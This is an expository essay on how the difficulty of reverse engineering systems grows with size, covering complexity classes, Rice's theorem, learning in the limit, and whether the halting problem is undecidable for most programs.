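# How the difficulty of reverse engineering grows with system size, and how common the hard cases are

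## What a reverse engineering problem is, and how its difficulty is measured

Reverse engineering is the work of finding out how an existing system produces its behaviour, usually without help from whoever designed it. Engineers do it to rival products and to old software whose documentation is lost. Biologists attempt something similar with gene networks and nervous systems, and computer scientists attempt it with trained neural networks, where they can read every parameter without knowing what it does. Methods that work on a small system often need far more data or computing time on a larger one, and theorists have proved that some versions of the task are intractable and that no algorithm can solve others. These proofs concern the hardest systems of each size, and it is less settled whether the brains, chips and networks that people actually study are among them.

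### Four choices that fix the problem

The difficulty of reverse engineering a box with 1,000 switches and a lamp depends on four choices, and changing any one of them can turn an hour's work into a task that can never be finished. The first is the mechanism class, the set of possible mechanisms among which the investigator must choose. The second is access, meaning whether the investigator may only watch, or may choose inputs, tamper with parts, or read the full description. The third is what counts as success, and the fourth is which size parameter to measure growth against.

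The mechanism class matters most in the box's case. Suppose the lamp can depend on n switches in any arbitrary way. The switches have 2^n settings, and the lamp is either on or off for each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules (Boolean functions). Since k yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^k rules, identifying the right one takes at least 2^n answers, which means trying every setting. That is 1,024 trials with 10 switches, over a billion with 30, and a 302-digit number with 1,000. No strategy for choosing settings can reduce this number, because the results so far give no information about untried settings.

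Now suppose the investigator knows that the lamp comes on exactly when three particular switches are all on (the logical AND of the three), but not which three. The box is the same, but there are now only 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 candidates, one for each way to pick three switches. That number is between 2^27 (about 134 million) and 2^28 (about 268 million), so the counting argument shows only that the investigator needs at least 28 yes/no answers.

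A simple procedure comes close to that minimum. It starts with every switch on, so the lamp is lit. Turning off the first 500 switches makes the lamp go dark if at least one of the three is in that half; otherwise it stays lit. Repeated halving finds the lowest-numbered of the three in at most 10 trials, and finding the other two the same way brings the total to at most 30.

That procedure depends on having enough access to choose the inputs. Someone who can only watch while coin tosses set the switches will see the lamp lit one time in eight. Each time it is lit, the watcher can rule out every switch that is off, which is about half of the remaining irrelevant ones. After 17 lit observations, or roughly 136 observations in all, the chance that any irrelevant switch remains is below one per cent. But if each switch is on only one per cent of the time, the lamp lights only about once in a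 million observations.

The least demanding standard of success is a model with the same input-output behaviour, which thirty trials are enough to recover for the box. A stricter standard is a model with the same internal structure. No number of trials on the switches can recover the box's wiring, because different wirings can make the lamp behave identically for every setting. For example, one gate could combine switches A and B, with a second gate adding C, or the first gate could combine B and C, with the second adding A.

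Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a different kind of standard, prompted partly by an earlier attempt to understand a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience. The investigator starts with the system's "source code", meaning the graph of connections and the function at every node, and must produce a program of at most M bits. Given any new behaviour from an agreed list, the program must output the smallest set of changes to the system that would bring it about. The limit on bits rules out a stored table of every possible change. One of their toy systems is an N-by-N grid in which a message travels along the diagonal. A program that redirects the message to any chosen node needs only about log N bits, although the grid has N² nodes.

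This standard can distinguish mechanisms that fit the same looser summary. In Gurushankar and Grover's toy version of the brain's reward circuit, one population of neurons raises the signals that reach two downstream regions and another population lowers them. If both regions receive the difference between the two populations' outputs, a single intervention can set both signals to the target. If one region receives the ratio instead, setting both signals may take two interventions. The summary "one population excites and the other inhibits" is true in both cases, but it doesn't predict which intervention will work.

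Whether a reverse engineering problem counts as feasible can depend on how its size is measured. A machine with 50 on/off components has up to 2^50 internal states, so a method that needs resources proportional to the number of states can need exponentially more as components are added. *The sample complexity of computational inverse problems*, an introduction to fitting computational models to observed behaviour, states that for data needs to grow polynomially with the number of dimensions, they must grow only logarithmically with the number of states.

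### Observations, queries and computation

The difficulty of reverse engineering has three separate measures, which are the number of observations, the number of queries, and the amount of computation needed to infer the mechanism. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy, regardless of computing power. Because the data are random, theorists require only that the inferred model be close enough to the truth with high enough probability, a standard called "probably approximately correct". A query is an experiment in which the investigator chooses an input or intervention and observes the response. Computation is the work of turning the records into a mechanism.

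*The sample complexity of computational inverse problems* stresses that sample complexity depends on what one is trying to learn about, not on the fitting method, so the same bound applies to every method. Strictly, it depends on the mechanism class, so an investigator with only one candidate mechanism needs no data, however complicated the system is.

The number of queries needed can be far higher than the lower bound given by counting. For example, a combination lock might have 20 switches and a lamp that lights for exactly one of their 2^20 settings. Counting gives a lower bound of 20 queries, but each failed trial rules out only one setting, so an unlucky investigator needs 1,048,575.

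Computation can also be the only obstacle. If a device multiplies two secret 500-digit prime numbers and displays the product, one observation determines the primes and further experiments add nothing, but no published method can extract them on existing machines. Other problems need little computation even though they have a huge number of candidates. If the lamp depends on 10 switches out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 candidates, far too many to test one at a time. Crossing out every switch that was off while the lamp was lit avoids that search.

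### Growth rates and complexity classes

Theorists mainly distinguish polynomial growth, where the work required is at most some fixed power of the size n, from exponential growth, where each added unit of size multiplies the work. *Complexity*, a set of course notes, compares an algorithm that takes n² seconds with one that takes 2^n seconds. At n = 50, the first takes about 42 minutes and the second about 36 million years. Faster hardware hardly helps the second algorithm. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs about 32 times as large with the first algorithm, but only about 10 units larger with the second. Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that this kind of difficulty is intrinsic to the function being computed, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts.

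P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every instance, where an instance is one particular system to reverse engineer. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Suppose the investigator has the full circuit diagram of a box without memory and asks whether any setting of its n switches lights the lamp. Checking a proposed setting takes a single pass through the diagram, but finding one that works may mean trying all 2^n settings. Most researchers believe that P is strictly smaller than NP. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Nobody has proved it, and Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reported that researchers were unsure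 even where to start a proof.

Without such a proof, theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction translates one problem into another, which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on three on/off variables, can all hold at once. One can quickly draw any such list as a circuit whose lamp lights exactly when every condition holds. A fast method for deciding whether any setting of the variables lights the lamp would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, since they all translate into 3-SAT. This makes the lamp problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. To show that a new problem is hard, one must translate a known hard problem into it, not the other way around.

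NP-hardness does not by itself imply that a problem takes exponential time. That requires a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which is now in doubt. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed in October 2026 that an AI model had disproved it. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's claimed algorithm takes subexponential but not polynomial time, so P versus NP would stay open. At the time of the announcement, proof-checking software had accepted the argument, but no outside expert had validated it. If the claim survives review, results that assume the hypothesis will need revising, but NP-hardness proofs will still hold.

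If the box has memory, its n components can feed back into one another and change over time, and an investigator might ask whether component 7 ever switches on. The box may pass through an exponential number of states before that happens. An algorithm can still answer the question with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. Problems that can be solved with that much memory form the class PSPACE, and this one is among the hardest in the class. So is the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, according to the *List of complexity classes* on Esolang, a hobbyists' wiki. Rush Hour also asks whether a sequence of moves can reach a certain configuration. PSPACE contains NP, but no accepted proof shows that it is larger than even P. The question about component 7 is easy to answer from an explicit list of states and transitions, because the investigator can follow the transitions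 from one state to the next, but the list can have 2^n entries.

Finally, Gurushankar and Grover prove that if each component can hold any of infinitely many values, no algorithm can determine, for every system and every node, whether the node ever becomes active. Such a problem is called undecidable, though an algorithm may still solve many instances of it.

### Worst, average and generic cases

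*Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) points out that the classes P and NP are based on worst-case complexity, the time needed to solve the hardest instance of each size. One hard instance per size is enough to make a problem's worst-case complexity exponential, even if such instances are a vanishing share of the total.

Average-case complexity is how much computation a problem takes on instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, therefore treat the object of study as a problem paired with a distribution. They show that the mean running time is a misleading measure because a change of machine can turn it from polynomial to exponential. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, which takes 2^n. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the bad one adds a single step to the mean.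 On a type of machine that squares every running time, the bad input takes 4^n steps and adds 2^n to the mean, which is then exponential. The median is also misleading, since an algorithm can take exponential time on 30 per cent of inputs and still have a polynomial median.

Leonid Levin's definition avoids both faults. It requires the probability of running longer than T to be at most a polynomial in n divided by T^c, for some constant c above zero, so slower runs must be rarer. Both machines in the example meet this requirement because the bad input's probability, 1/2^n, equals 1/T on the original machine and 1/√T on the slower one, where T is the machine's running time on that input.

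Generic-case complexity is less strict than average-case complexity. *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* (Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2002) defines it using algorithms that never give a wrong answer but may give none. The algorithm must answer within the time bound on a share of instances that tends to one as size grows, and its behaviour on the rest does not count. Even an undecidable problem can be generically easy. A problem can also be generically easy but hard on average. If one instance in n takes 2^n steps and the others take n², for example, the problem is generically polynomial but fails Levin's test. At n = 1,000, an investigator would meet a hopeless case about once in a thousand instances. *Average-case complexity and decision problems in group theory* (Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2005) shows that running a fast partial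 algorithm alongside a slower complete one can sometimes make such a problem easy on average too, provided the hard share shrinks exponentially and the complete algorithm is not too slow.

"Typical" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies a distribution over instances. Average-case results are highly sensitive to that choice, according to *Generic Computability, Turing Reducibility and Asymptotic Density* (2010). Bogdanov and Trevisan describe an extreme case, a distribution under which any NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. Generic-case results also depend on a distribution, usually one that weights all strings up to a given length equally. Kapovich and colleagues suspected that just rewriting the instances in another notation could change the outcome.

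The switch box shows how much difficulty depends on the distribution. If a rule is drawn at random from all 2^(2^n), then by the same counting argument, the chance that some description is at least 11 bits shorter than the full table of answers is below one in a thousand. Under that distribution, the typical box is almost as hard as the worst. Boxes built for a purpose come from a different distribution.

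The question of how difficulty grows with system size is therefore how much the required observations, queries and computation each increase with a size parameter, for a given mechanism class, form of access and standard of success. Gurushankar and Grover end their paper by asking a version of this question. The question of how common the hard cases are is what fraction of instances need close to the worst-case amount of these resources, under the distribution the systems actually come from. Researchers can rerun the training procedure that produces a neural network with new random seeds, but they can't rerun the evolution that produced a fly's brain.

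## Questions about mechanisms that no algorithm can always answer

There is no general method for answering some questions about what a system does, even if an investigator can read the system's full description without error and compute for as long as necessary. This follows from a much older result about computer programs, which Gurushankar and Grover use to prove that their version of reverse engineering is undecidable.

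### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program H always answers correctly. Then a second program, D, could take the text of any program P and use H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H answered that it wouldn't, and runs forever if H answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

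In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose, for example, that a checker could read any program and determine whether it doubles, meaning that it outputs 2n for every number n. To find out whether a program A stops on input i, we could write a program T that takes a number n, runs A on i, discards the result, and then outputs 2n. T doubles every number if A stops on i, and outputs nothing if A runs forever. Checking whether T doubles would therefore determine whether A stops on i, which no algorithm can do for every A and i.

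The argument also works for another property if we replace the second step of T with any program that has that property, provided that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. If a program with no output has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property instead. This is enough because a checker for one is also a checker for the other.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, or some questions about how it runs. For example, one can decide whether a program takes more than 1,000 steps on input 0 by running it for 1,000 steps. But no general algorithm can reliably confirm that an investigator's simplified model of a program always behaves like the program itself.

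### Reverse engineering with the full source code

To apply Rice's theorem to neural circuits, Gurushankar and Grover formally model a circuit as a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node stores one symbol from a set called the alphabet. At every time step, a node replaces its symbol with a function of that symbol, the symbols of the nodes that feed into it, and at most one symbol of outside input. The system's output is the first nonzero symbols at designated nodes. Each intervention changes the function at one node at one time step.

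The agent doing the reverse engineering receives the source code and a list of goals. Each goal is a set of equally acceptable input-output behaviours, such as all those that amount to healthy motivation in a model of the brain's reward circuit. The agent's program can be at most M bits long. For any goal on the list, it must return the smallest set of interventions that achieves the goal, or "no solution" if achieving it would take more than L interventions. Before answering, the program may try out up to Q sets of interventions. Each trial reveals only whether the resulting behaviour meets a goal that the program specifies.

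How much such a system can compute depends on the alphabet. Gurushankar and Grover prove in their first theorem that systems with a finite alphabet are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Systems with a countably infinite alphabet, such as the fractions, and a computable function at every node are equivalent to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. The extra power comes from unlimited precision, since a fraction can have any number of digits and a single node can therefore store a text of any length.

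Their main theorem is that when the alphabet is infinite and Q is zero, no algorithm can do the agent's job for every system, even if M is unlimited. The proof uses only whether the smallest set of interventions is empty. It starts with a goal that some systems already meet and others don't. If a suitable agent existed, one could give it any system and run the program it wrote, which would return the empty set exactly when the system already met the goal. Since these systems can imitate every Turing machine, this procedure would decide a behavioural property of every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

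The theorem rules out any single procedure that finds a correct program for every system, but it doesn't make any particular system impossible to reverse engineer. For a single system and a finite list of goals, a correct program always exists, because it could contain a table of the right answers.

The condition that Q is zero also matters, because with one trial the program could test an empty set of interventions and learn whether the system already met the goal, which the proof shows to be uncomputable. Real experimenters don't have such a trial, because a goal like "doubles every number" covers infinitely many inputs, and no finite experiment can check them all.

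Some less demanding questions are also undecidable. Gurushankar and Grover prove in an appendix that no algorithm can always determine whether a node ever becomes active. Their proof is similar. It translates any Turing machine into a system whose output node becomes active exactly when the machine accepts an input. Deciding whether the node is ever active would then decide whether the machine accepts any input, which is another behavioural property. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its output stays within a factor k of a given function on all inputs. A system could be accurate on every input anyone has tried, yet contain a hidden program that makes all later outputs wrong if that program ever halts.

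Gurushankar and Grover also give examples that an agent can solve. In their grid, a message travels along the diagonal. The agent is a program that receives the coordinates of the node that should get the message, say (7, 3). It lowers the larger coordinate one step at a time until the two are equal, which gives a path from (7, 3) to the diagonal at (3, 3). The nodes on that path are the places to intervene.

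Their other main example is a network that computes the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. N inputs pass through log₂ N layers to N outputs, in a wiring pattern called a butterfly. The goal is to alter a chosen subset of the outputs, and no others, with one intervention. A change k layers before the end spreads to 2^k outputs, so one intervention can work only if the size of the subset is a power of two. If the subset has four outputs, the program steps back two layers from any of them and tests once whether changing the node it reaches alters exactly those four. The program needs memory proportional to N, while a table of answers would need an entry for each of the 2^N subsets.

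Both solutions depend on a regular wiring plan that the agent can recognise. The Fourier network also has a finite alphabet, so the undecidability theorem does not cover it.

### Systems with finite memory

Every real system has finite memory, so one could object that undecidability is irrelevant to brains and chips. Gurushankar and Grover grant that their problems become decidable if the alphabet is finite. A system of n nodes, each holding one of s symbols, has s^n states. Without outside input, it must return to an earlier state within s^n steps and then repeat itself forever. Running it for s^n steps therefore shows whether a node ever becomes active.

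That method is practical only for tiny systems. A kilobyte of memory amounts to 8,192 on/off nodes, which have 2^8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Tachikawa discusses the same objection in physics. Other physicists had proved that no algorithm can always determine whether the gap between the lowest energy level of a quantum spin system (a grid of interacting quantum particles) and the next one closes as the grid becomes infinitely large. A philosophical analysis dismissed the result because a computer can calculate the properties of any finite grid. Tachikawa replies that the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the grid, which makes the calculation impossible in practice for large grids.

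This reply is incomplete, because a huge number of states doesn't by itself make a question hard. A 100-bit counter passes through 2^100 states, but a simple calculation gives its reading after any number of steps. Supporting the reply requires evidence that no such shortcut works for every system.

Reachability is the question of whether a network of n on/off nodes ever gets from one given configuration to another. For finite networks, the best evidence is that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. *Most Permissive Semantics of Boolean Networks* (2018) explains that a step-by-step search has to store only the current configuration and an n-bit counter that determines when to give up.

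An algorithm that follows the kilobyte network step by step would therefore need only about two kilobytes of memory, however long it ran. The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE translates reaction systems into networks. Reaction systems are simplified models of chemistry in which each reaction requires some substances to be present and others to be absent. The result holds whether the nodes update all at once or one at a time, and *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (2024) extends it to networks where the nodes within each group take turns while the groups run in parallel.

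Simple wiring doesn't remove the difficulty either. Eiben, Ganian and colleagues (2023), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Synchronous Dynamical Systems*, prove that reachability remains PSPACE-complete when the network is almost a tree and no node receives more than three connections. Their proof uses a chain in which each node's next state depends only on its own state and that of the node before it:

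- The first node flips at every step.
- Each even-numbered node turns on if its state matched its predecessor's, and off otherwise.
- Each later odd-numbered node turns on only if it was off and its predecessor was on.

A chain of 200 nodes that starts with every node off goes through at least 2^101 configurations before it repeats. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 80 trillion years.

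Reachability is easier to decide in networks without long paths. Eiben and colleagues show that it is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is treedepth, which stays small only if the network has no long path, ignoring the direction of the connections. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and can grow faster only with the treedepth. A network with a million nodes attached to one hub has a treedepth of two. But it is hard to decide whether even such a network eventually stops changing from every starting configuration.

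Gurushankar and Grover close by asking how the difficulty of decidable reverse engineering problems grows with system size. The reachability results also give a worst-case answer for at least one such problem, deciding whether a single node ever becomes active. Given any network and target configuration, we can add a node that turns on only when all the others match the target. Deciding whether the new node ever becomes active is then as hard as deciding reachability. The intervention problem is at least as hard, because one possible goal is for an output node to become active, and the agent must recognise when this requires no change.

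The objection is correct that undecidability doesn't apply to finite systems, but these systems can still be hard to reverse engineer. This claim is weaker than undecidability and depends on the unproved belief that PSPACE is larger than P. Like the undecidability theorem, it leaves open how many systems are hard.

### Inference from behaviour alone

An investigator who can only watch a system's behaviour faces another obstacle, which E. Mark Gold described in 1967. In his model, a language is any set of strings, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages but not which one is the true language. Strings from the true language appear one at a time, in any order, and each eventually appears. After every string, the learner names a candidate. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

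Gold proved that this is impossible for many simple classes, including the languages that finite automata produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the argument with sets of integers. Suppose the candidates include the set of all integers and, for each starting point, the set of all integers from there upwards. An adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, since it may be true. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If this goes on forever, every integer appears, so the true answer is "all integers", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

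The learner can't safely guess the larger set because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out, no example from the true language will ever contradict a guess that contains all of that language and more. Seeing strings that the system can't produce, labelled as such, solves this problem. The learner can then list all finite automata from the smallest up and always guess the first one that fits every string seen so far. Each wrong automaton listed before the first correct one eventually conflicts with some labelled string.

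Even a learner that succeeds in the limit may not know when it has succeeded. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with just two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The learner can guess "even" until an odd-length string appears, but no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer, because the adversary can delay the first odd-length string past any given number. If strings instead arrived at random, and at least one per cent of those from the larger set had odd length, about 460 examples would be enough for 99 per cent confidence.

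Dana Angluin showed that learners can identify pattern languages from positive examples alone. A pattern language contains every string that results from filling in the blanks of a template, so most of these languages are infinite. Learners can identify them because any given string fits only finitely many templates. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) therefore overstates Gold's result a little when it describes that result as ruling out essentially any interesting collection that contains an infinite language.

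The answer also changes if an algorithm only has to generate valid strings rather than identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually produce an endless supply of new, valid strings, though they may come from only a narrow part of the language. The task may still be impractical. *Language Generation* (2025) shows that for finite families of context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no computable bound exists on the number of examples the algorithm needs.

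In *Understanding observed complex systems*, Edmonds distinguishes the "easy" problem of finding processes that produce complex outcomes from the "hard" problem of finding which process produced an observed outcome. Using simple models of reverse engineering, he argues that the hard problem is infeasible in general, and that researchers are therefore wrong to assume, as they often do, that progress on the easy problem will help with the hard one, unless the processes have special properties that make them recoverable.

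Those special properties can matter a great deal even in a small network. Suppose a network has 20 on/off nodes, and each node's next state may depend in any way on all 20. A record of 1,000 steps shows what each node does in at most 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible states, so at least 2^1,047,576 rules per node still fit the data. Once the network starts to repeat itself, watching longer adds no information. But if each node depends on only three others, there are at most 291,840 possible rules per node. An investigator who could put the network into 160 randomly chosen states and observe the next state each time would identify all 20 rules with more than 99 per cent probability.

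## Whether undecidable problems are undecidable for most programs

Rice's theorem does not rule out an algorithm that answers correctly for nearly all programs and gives no answer for the rest. For the halting problem, whether such an algorithm exists depends on how we represent and count programs.

### Machines that fall off the tape

*The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all Turing machines of one common type. "Asymptotic probability one" means that the share of n-state machines the algorithm handles tends to one as n grows.

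A machine of this type works on a tape of squares that has a left end but continues forever to the right. Its program is a table with one entry for each combination of the n states and the two symbols that can be on the current square. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move (left or right) and the next state, which may be a special halting state. That allows 4(n + 1) choices for each of the 2n entries. The machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost square of a blank tape. If it ever tries to move left from that square, it crashes, which counts as not halting.

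The very simple algorithm described in *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) runs the machine until it halts, crashes or repeats a state. If the machine halts, the answer is yes, and if it crashes, the answer is no. If it repeats a state, the algorithm gives no answer, because the tape may have changed in the meantime and the machine may not be in an endless loop.

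To see why this nearly always produces an answer, suppose we choose a machine at random by filling in each entry of the table independently. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, every step uses a new entry, so each move is equally likely to be left or right, regardless of earlier moves. The machine's position is then a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape. Half of all machines crash on the first step by moving left off the tape. The chance that the walk stays on the tape for k steps is about 0.8/√k, which is 8 per cent for 100 steps and 0.8 per cent for 10,000.

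Meanwhile, a machine with many states is unlikely to repeat one early on. With a million states, the chance that it repeats a state or halts within 100 steps is at most about 0.5%. For any fixed number of steps, this chance tends to zero as the number of states grows, so almost all large machines crash before they repeat a state.

However, the share of unanswered cases falls slowly as the number of states, n, grows. A machine repeats a state after roughly √n steps if it hasn't already crashed, so the share shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). It is about 22 per cent for machines with 100 states and still about 2.6 per cent for machines with a million.

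The algorithm also doesn't help with programs that anyone would want to analyse. It gives an answer only for machines that use each state at most once, which contain no loops and stop or crash within n steps. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture has to repeat the same instructions for each number it tests, so the algorithm gives no answer for it. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) attributes the theorem to the abundance of "trivially non-halting programs" and argues that it calls for a stricter standard than generic solvability.

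### Other ways to count programs

Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that their proof depends on the model of computation. It requires a tape with a left end that the machine's head can fall off, so it does not apply to tapes that are infinite in both directions. *Generic case completeness* (2016) lists as an open problem whether the result still holds for such tapes.

Slightly changing which tables count as programs reverses the result. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, considers "normalized" machines, whose tables cannot refer to high-numbered states near the beginning. This doesn't reduce what the machines can compute, since every Turing machine has a normalized equivalent. Rybalov proves that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all normalized machines, whether the tape is infinite in one direction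 or both.

The difference comes from how often small machines occur inside large ones. A machine with n states behaves like a given five-state machine if its first ten table entries match, because it then never leaves the first five states. In Hamkins and Miasnikov's count, the chance of such a match is 1/(4(n + 1))^10, or about 1 in 10^66 for machines with a million states. If the early entries can refer to only a few states, the chance stays the same however large n becomes. Copies of each small machine then make up a fixed share of the large ones. An algorithm that decided halting for almost all machines would have to decide it for some copies of each small machine, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

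Relabelling the inputs can also make a problem easy. According to *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, most natural problems become generically solvable under some computable permutation, a mechanical way of rearranging the inputs. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler likewise stress in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* that the quality of any approximate solution depends heavily on the programming language.

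Even where an algorithm succeeds on almost all programs, it may be impossible to tell in advance which ones. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) constructs universal languages, which can express every program, in which the share of programs that halt tends to one. Running a program and waiting therefore gives the right answer almost every time. But no algorithm can identify a set containing almost all programs and correctly decide halting for every program in it. While a program is still running, an observer can't tell whether it is slow or will never stop.

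In *Most programs stop quickly or never halt*, Calude and Stay (2008) prove that for any k, one can compute a cutoff time T such that a program of a given length still running at T has less than a 1 in 2^k chance of ever halting. The result holds for any universal machine, but the probability is over randomly drawn running times as well as programs. Calude and Stay assume that the running times follow a computable distribution, and every such distribution makes very long times rare. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because this assumption contains much of the conclusion, and the actual running times of halting programs can exceed any computable bound.

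### Languages that waste no space

Some languages make the halting problem easy for most programs only because they waste space. Suppose a language runs a program only if it is followed by as many zeros as it has bits, and loops forever on any other string. Almost every string lacks these zeros, so it trivially fails to halt. The language can still express every program, but each one takes up twice as many bits as it needs.

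*Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2016) excludes this kind of padding by considering only optimal languages. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any given output is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. The constant may depend on the other language but not on the output. Doubling the length of every program violates this condition.

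They prove that, for an optimal language, no algorithm's failure rate tends to zero as the limit on program length grows. For each algorithm there is a fraction ε above zero such that, at every large enough n, the algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on more than ε of the programs of up to n bits. The same bound applies to randomised algorithms.

The proof concerns the number H of programs of up to n bits that halt:

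- Anyone who knew n and H could run all these programs in parallel until H of them had stopped. No others will ever stop, so this gives a complete list of outputs.
- They could then find a string that isn't on the list. No program of n bits or fewer produces this string, so the instructions for finding it must take more than n bits. H therefore has no description much shorter than n bits.
- Suppose an algorithm failed on only one program in 2^d. Counting the programs that it says will halt would give H to within about 2^(n−d), and correcting the count would take only about n − d bits.
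- This would be a description of H about d bits shorter than n. That is impossible for large d, so the failure rate can't fall below some fixed level.

The same argument shows that the share of programs that halt doesn't converge to a limit. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) point out in *What Percentage of Programs Halt?* that it also shows Hamkins and Miasnikov's way of writing programs isn't optimal. Their method is wasteful partly because renumbering a machine's states usually changes its table but never its behaviour, so a program with many states has a huge number of equivalent tables.

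Nevertheless, for any target failure rate, such as one per cent, some algorithm achieves it at infinitely many program lengths. The algorithm uses a rough value for the highest share of programs that halts at arbitrarily large lengths. At a length where the share is close to that value, it runs all the programs until nearly that share have halted, then classifies the rest as never halting. No algorithm can compute the highest share to arbitrary accuracy, so this guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists.

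An algorithm that must never give a wrong answer can face a stricter limit. In some programming languages, there is a fixed fraction ε such that every such algorithm leaves at least that fraction of programs unanswered at all large enough program lengths. This holds for languages into which every program from any other language can be mechanically translated by adding at most a constant number of bits. Bienvenu and colleagues trace the result to Nancy Lynch's *Approximations to the halting problem* (1974).

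Lynch's argument uses a problem on which a cautious algorithm almost always gives no answer. Bienvenu and colleagues use the problem of deciding whether a string is highly compressible, meaning that some program less than half its length produces it. An algorithm can confirm that a string is highly compressible by finding such a program, but the share of strings that have one shrinks toward zero as strings get longer. The algorithm can also certify only finitely many strings as not highly compressible. If it could certify infinitely many, a short program could find and print a certified string at least a million bits long. That program would be less than half the string's length, so the string would be highly compressible, contradicting the certification.

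An algorithm that is never wrong must therefore leave almost all strings undecided. In the languages Lynch considered, a fixed share of all programs halt exactly when a given string is compressible, and the algorithm must leave almost all of these programs undecided too.

These results remove the trivial solutions, but they still describe randomly generated programs. In most ordinary programming languages, nearly every random string of characters is a syntax error, so an algorithm that only checked syntax would do well on random strings but be useless on programs that people write. An optimal language avoids that problem, but its random strings still don't resemble programs that people write.

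### Making hard instances common

In *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) classify undecidable problems by the share of inputs an algorithm can handle. They call a set of inputs strongly generic if the share outside it shrinks exponentially with input size, and they show that the halting problem is undecidable on every strongly generic set. This result covers machines with a one-way tape, so no improvement to Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm could make the share of inputs it leaves unanswered shrink exponentially. Myasnikov and Rybalov also prove a version of Rice's theorem for strongly generic sets, which extends the result to many other questions about what programs do.

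The copies of small programs inside large machines explain why. The share of n-state machines that copy a given five-state machine is tiny, but it shrinks only as a power of n. If the share of machines the algorithm leaves unanswered shrank exponentially, it would eventually be smaller than the share of copies, so the algorithm would have to answer for at least one copy. Each copy halts if and only if the original does, so one answer settles the original. We could then decide whether any given five-state machine halts by searching through larger and larger copies until the algorithm answered for one. The same method would work for machines with any number of states, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

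Researchers call this technique cloning. *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (2024) describes it as grouping inputs into large sets, where all the inputs in a set have the same answer. Cloning is the main part of generic amplification, Myasnikov and Rybalov's method for turning an undecidable problem into one that is undecidable on every generic set. This stronger result requires the clones of each input to make up a share of all inputs that doesn't shrink to zero as input size grows.

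*Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2010) gives a simple example of a problem that stays undecidable even if an algorithm may leave a vanishing share of inputs unanswered. It uses any set A of whole numbers for which no algorithm can decide membership. Each input is a string that starts with some number n of zeros followed by a one, and the problem is to decide whether n is in A. Strings that start with exactly three zeros make up a sixteenth of all strings of any given length above three, and they all have the same answer. An algorithm that answered for almost all strings, and was never wrong, would have to answer for some of these and for some strings with every other value of n, so it would decide A.

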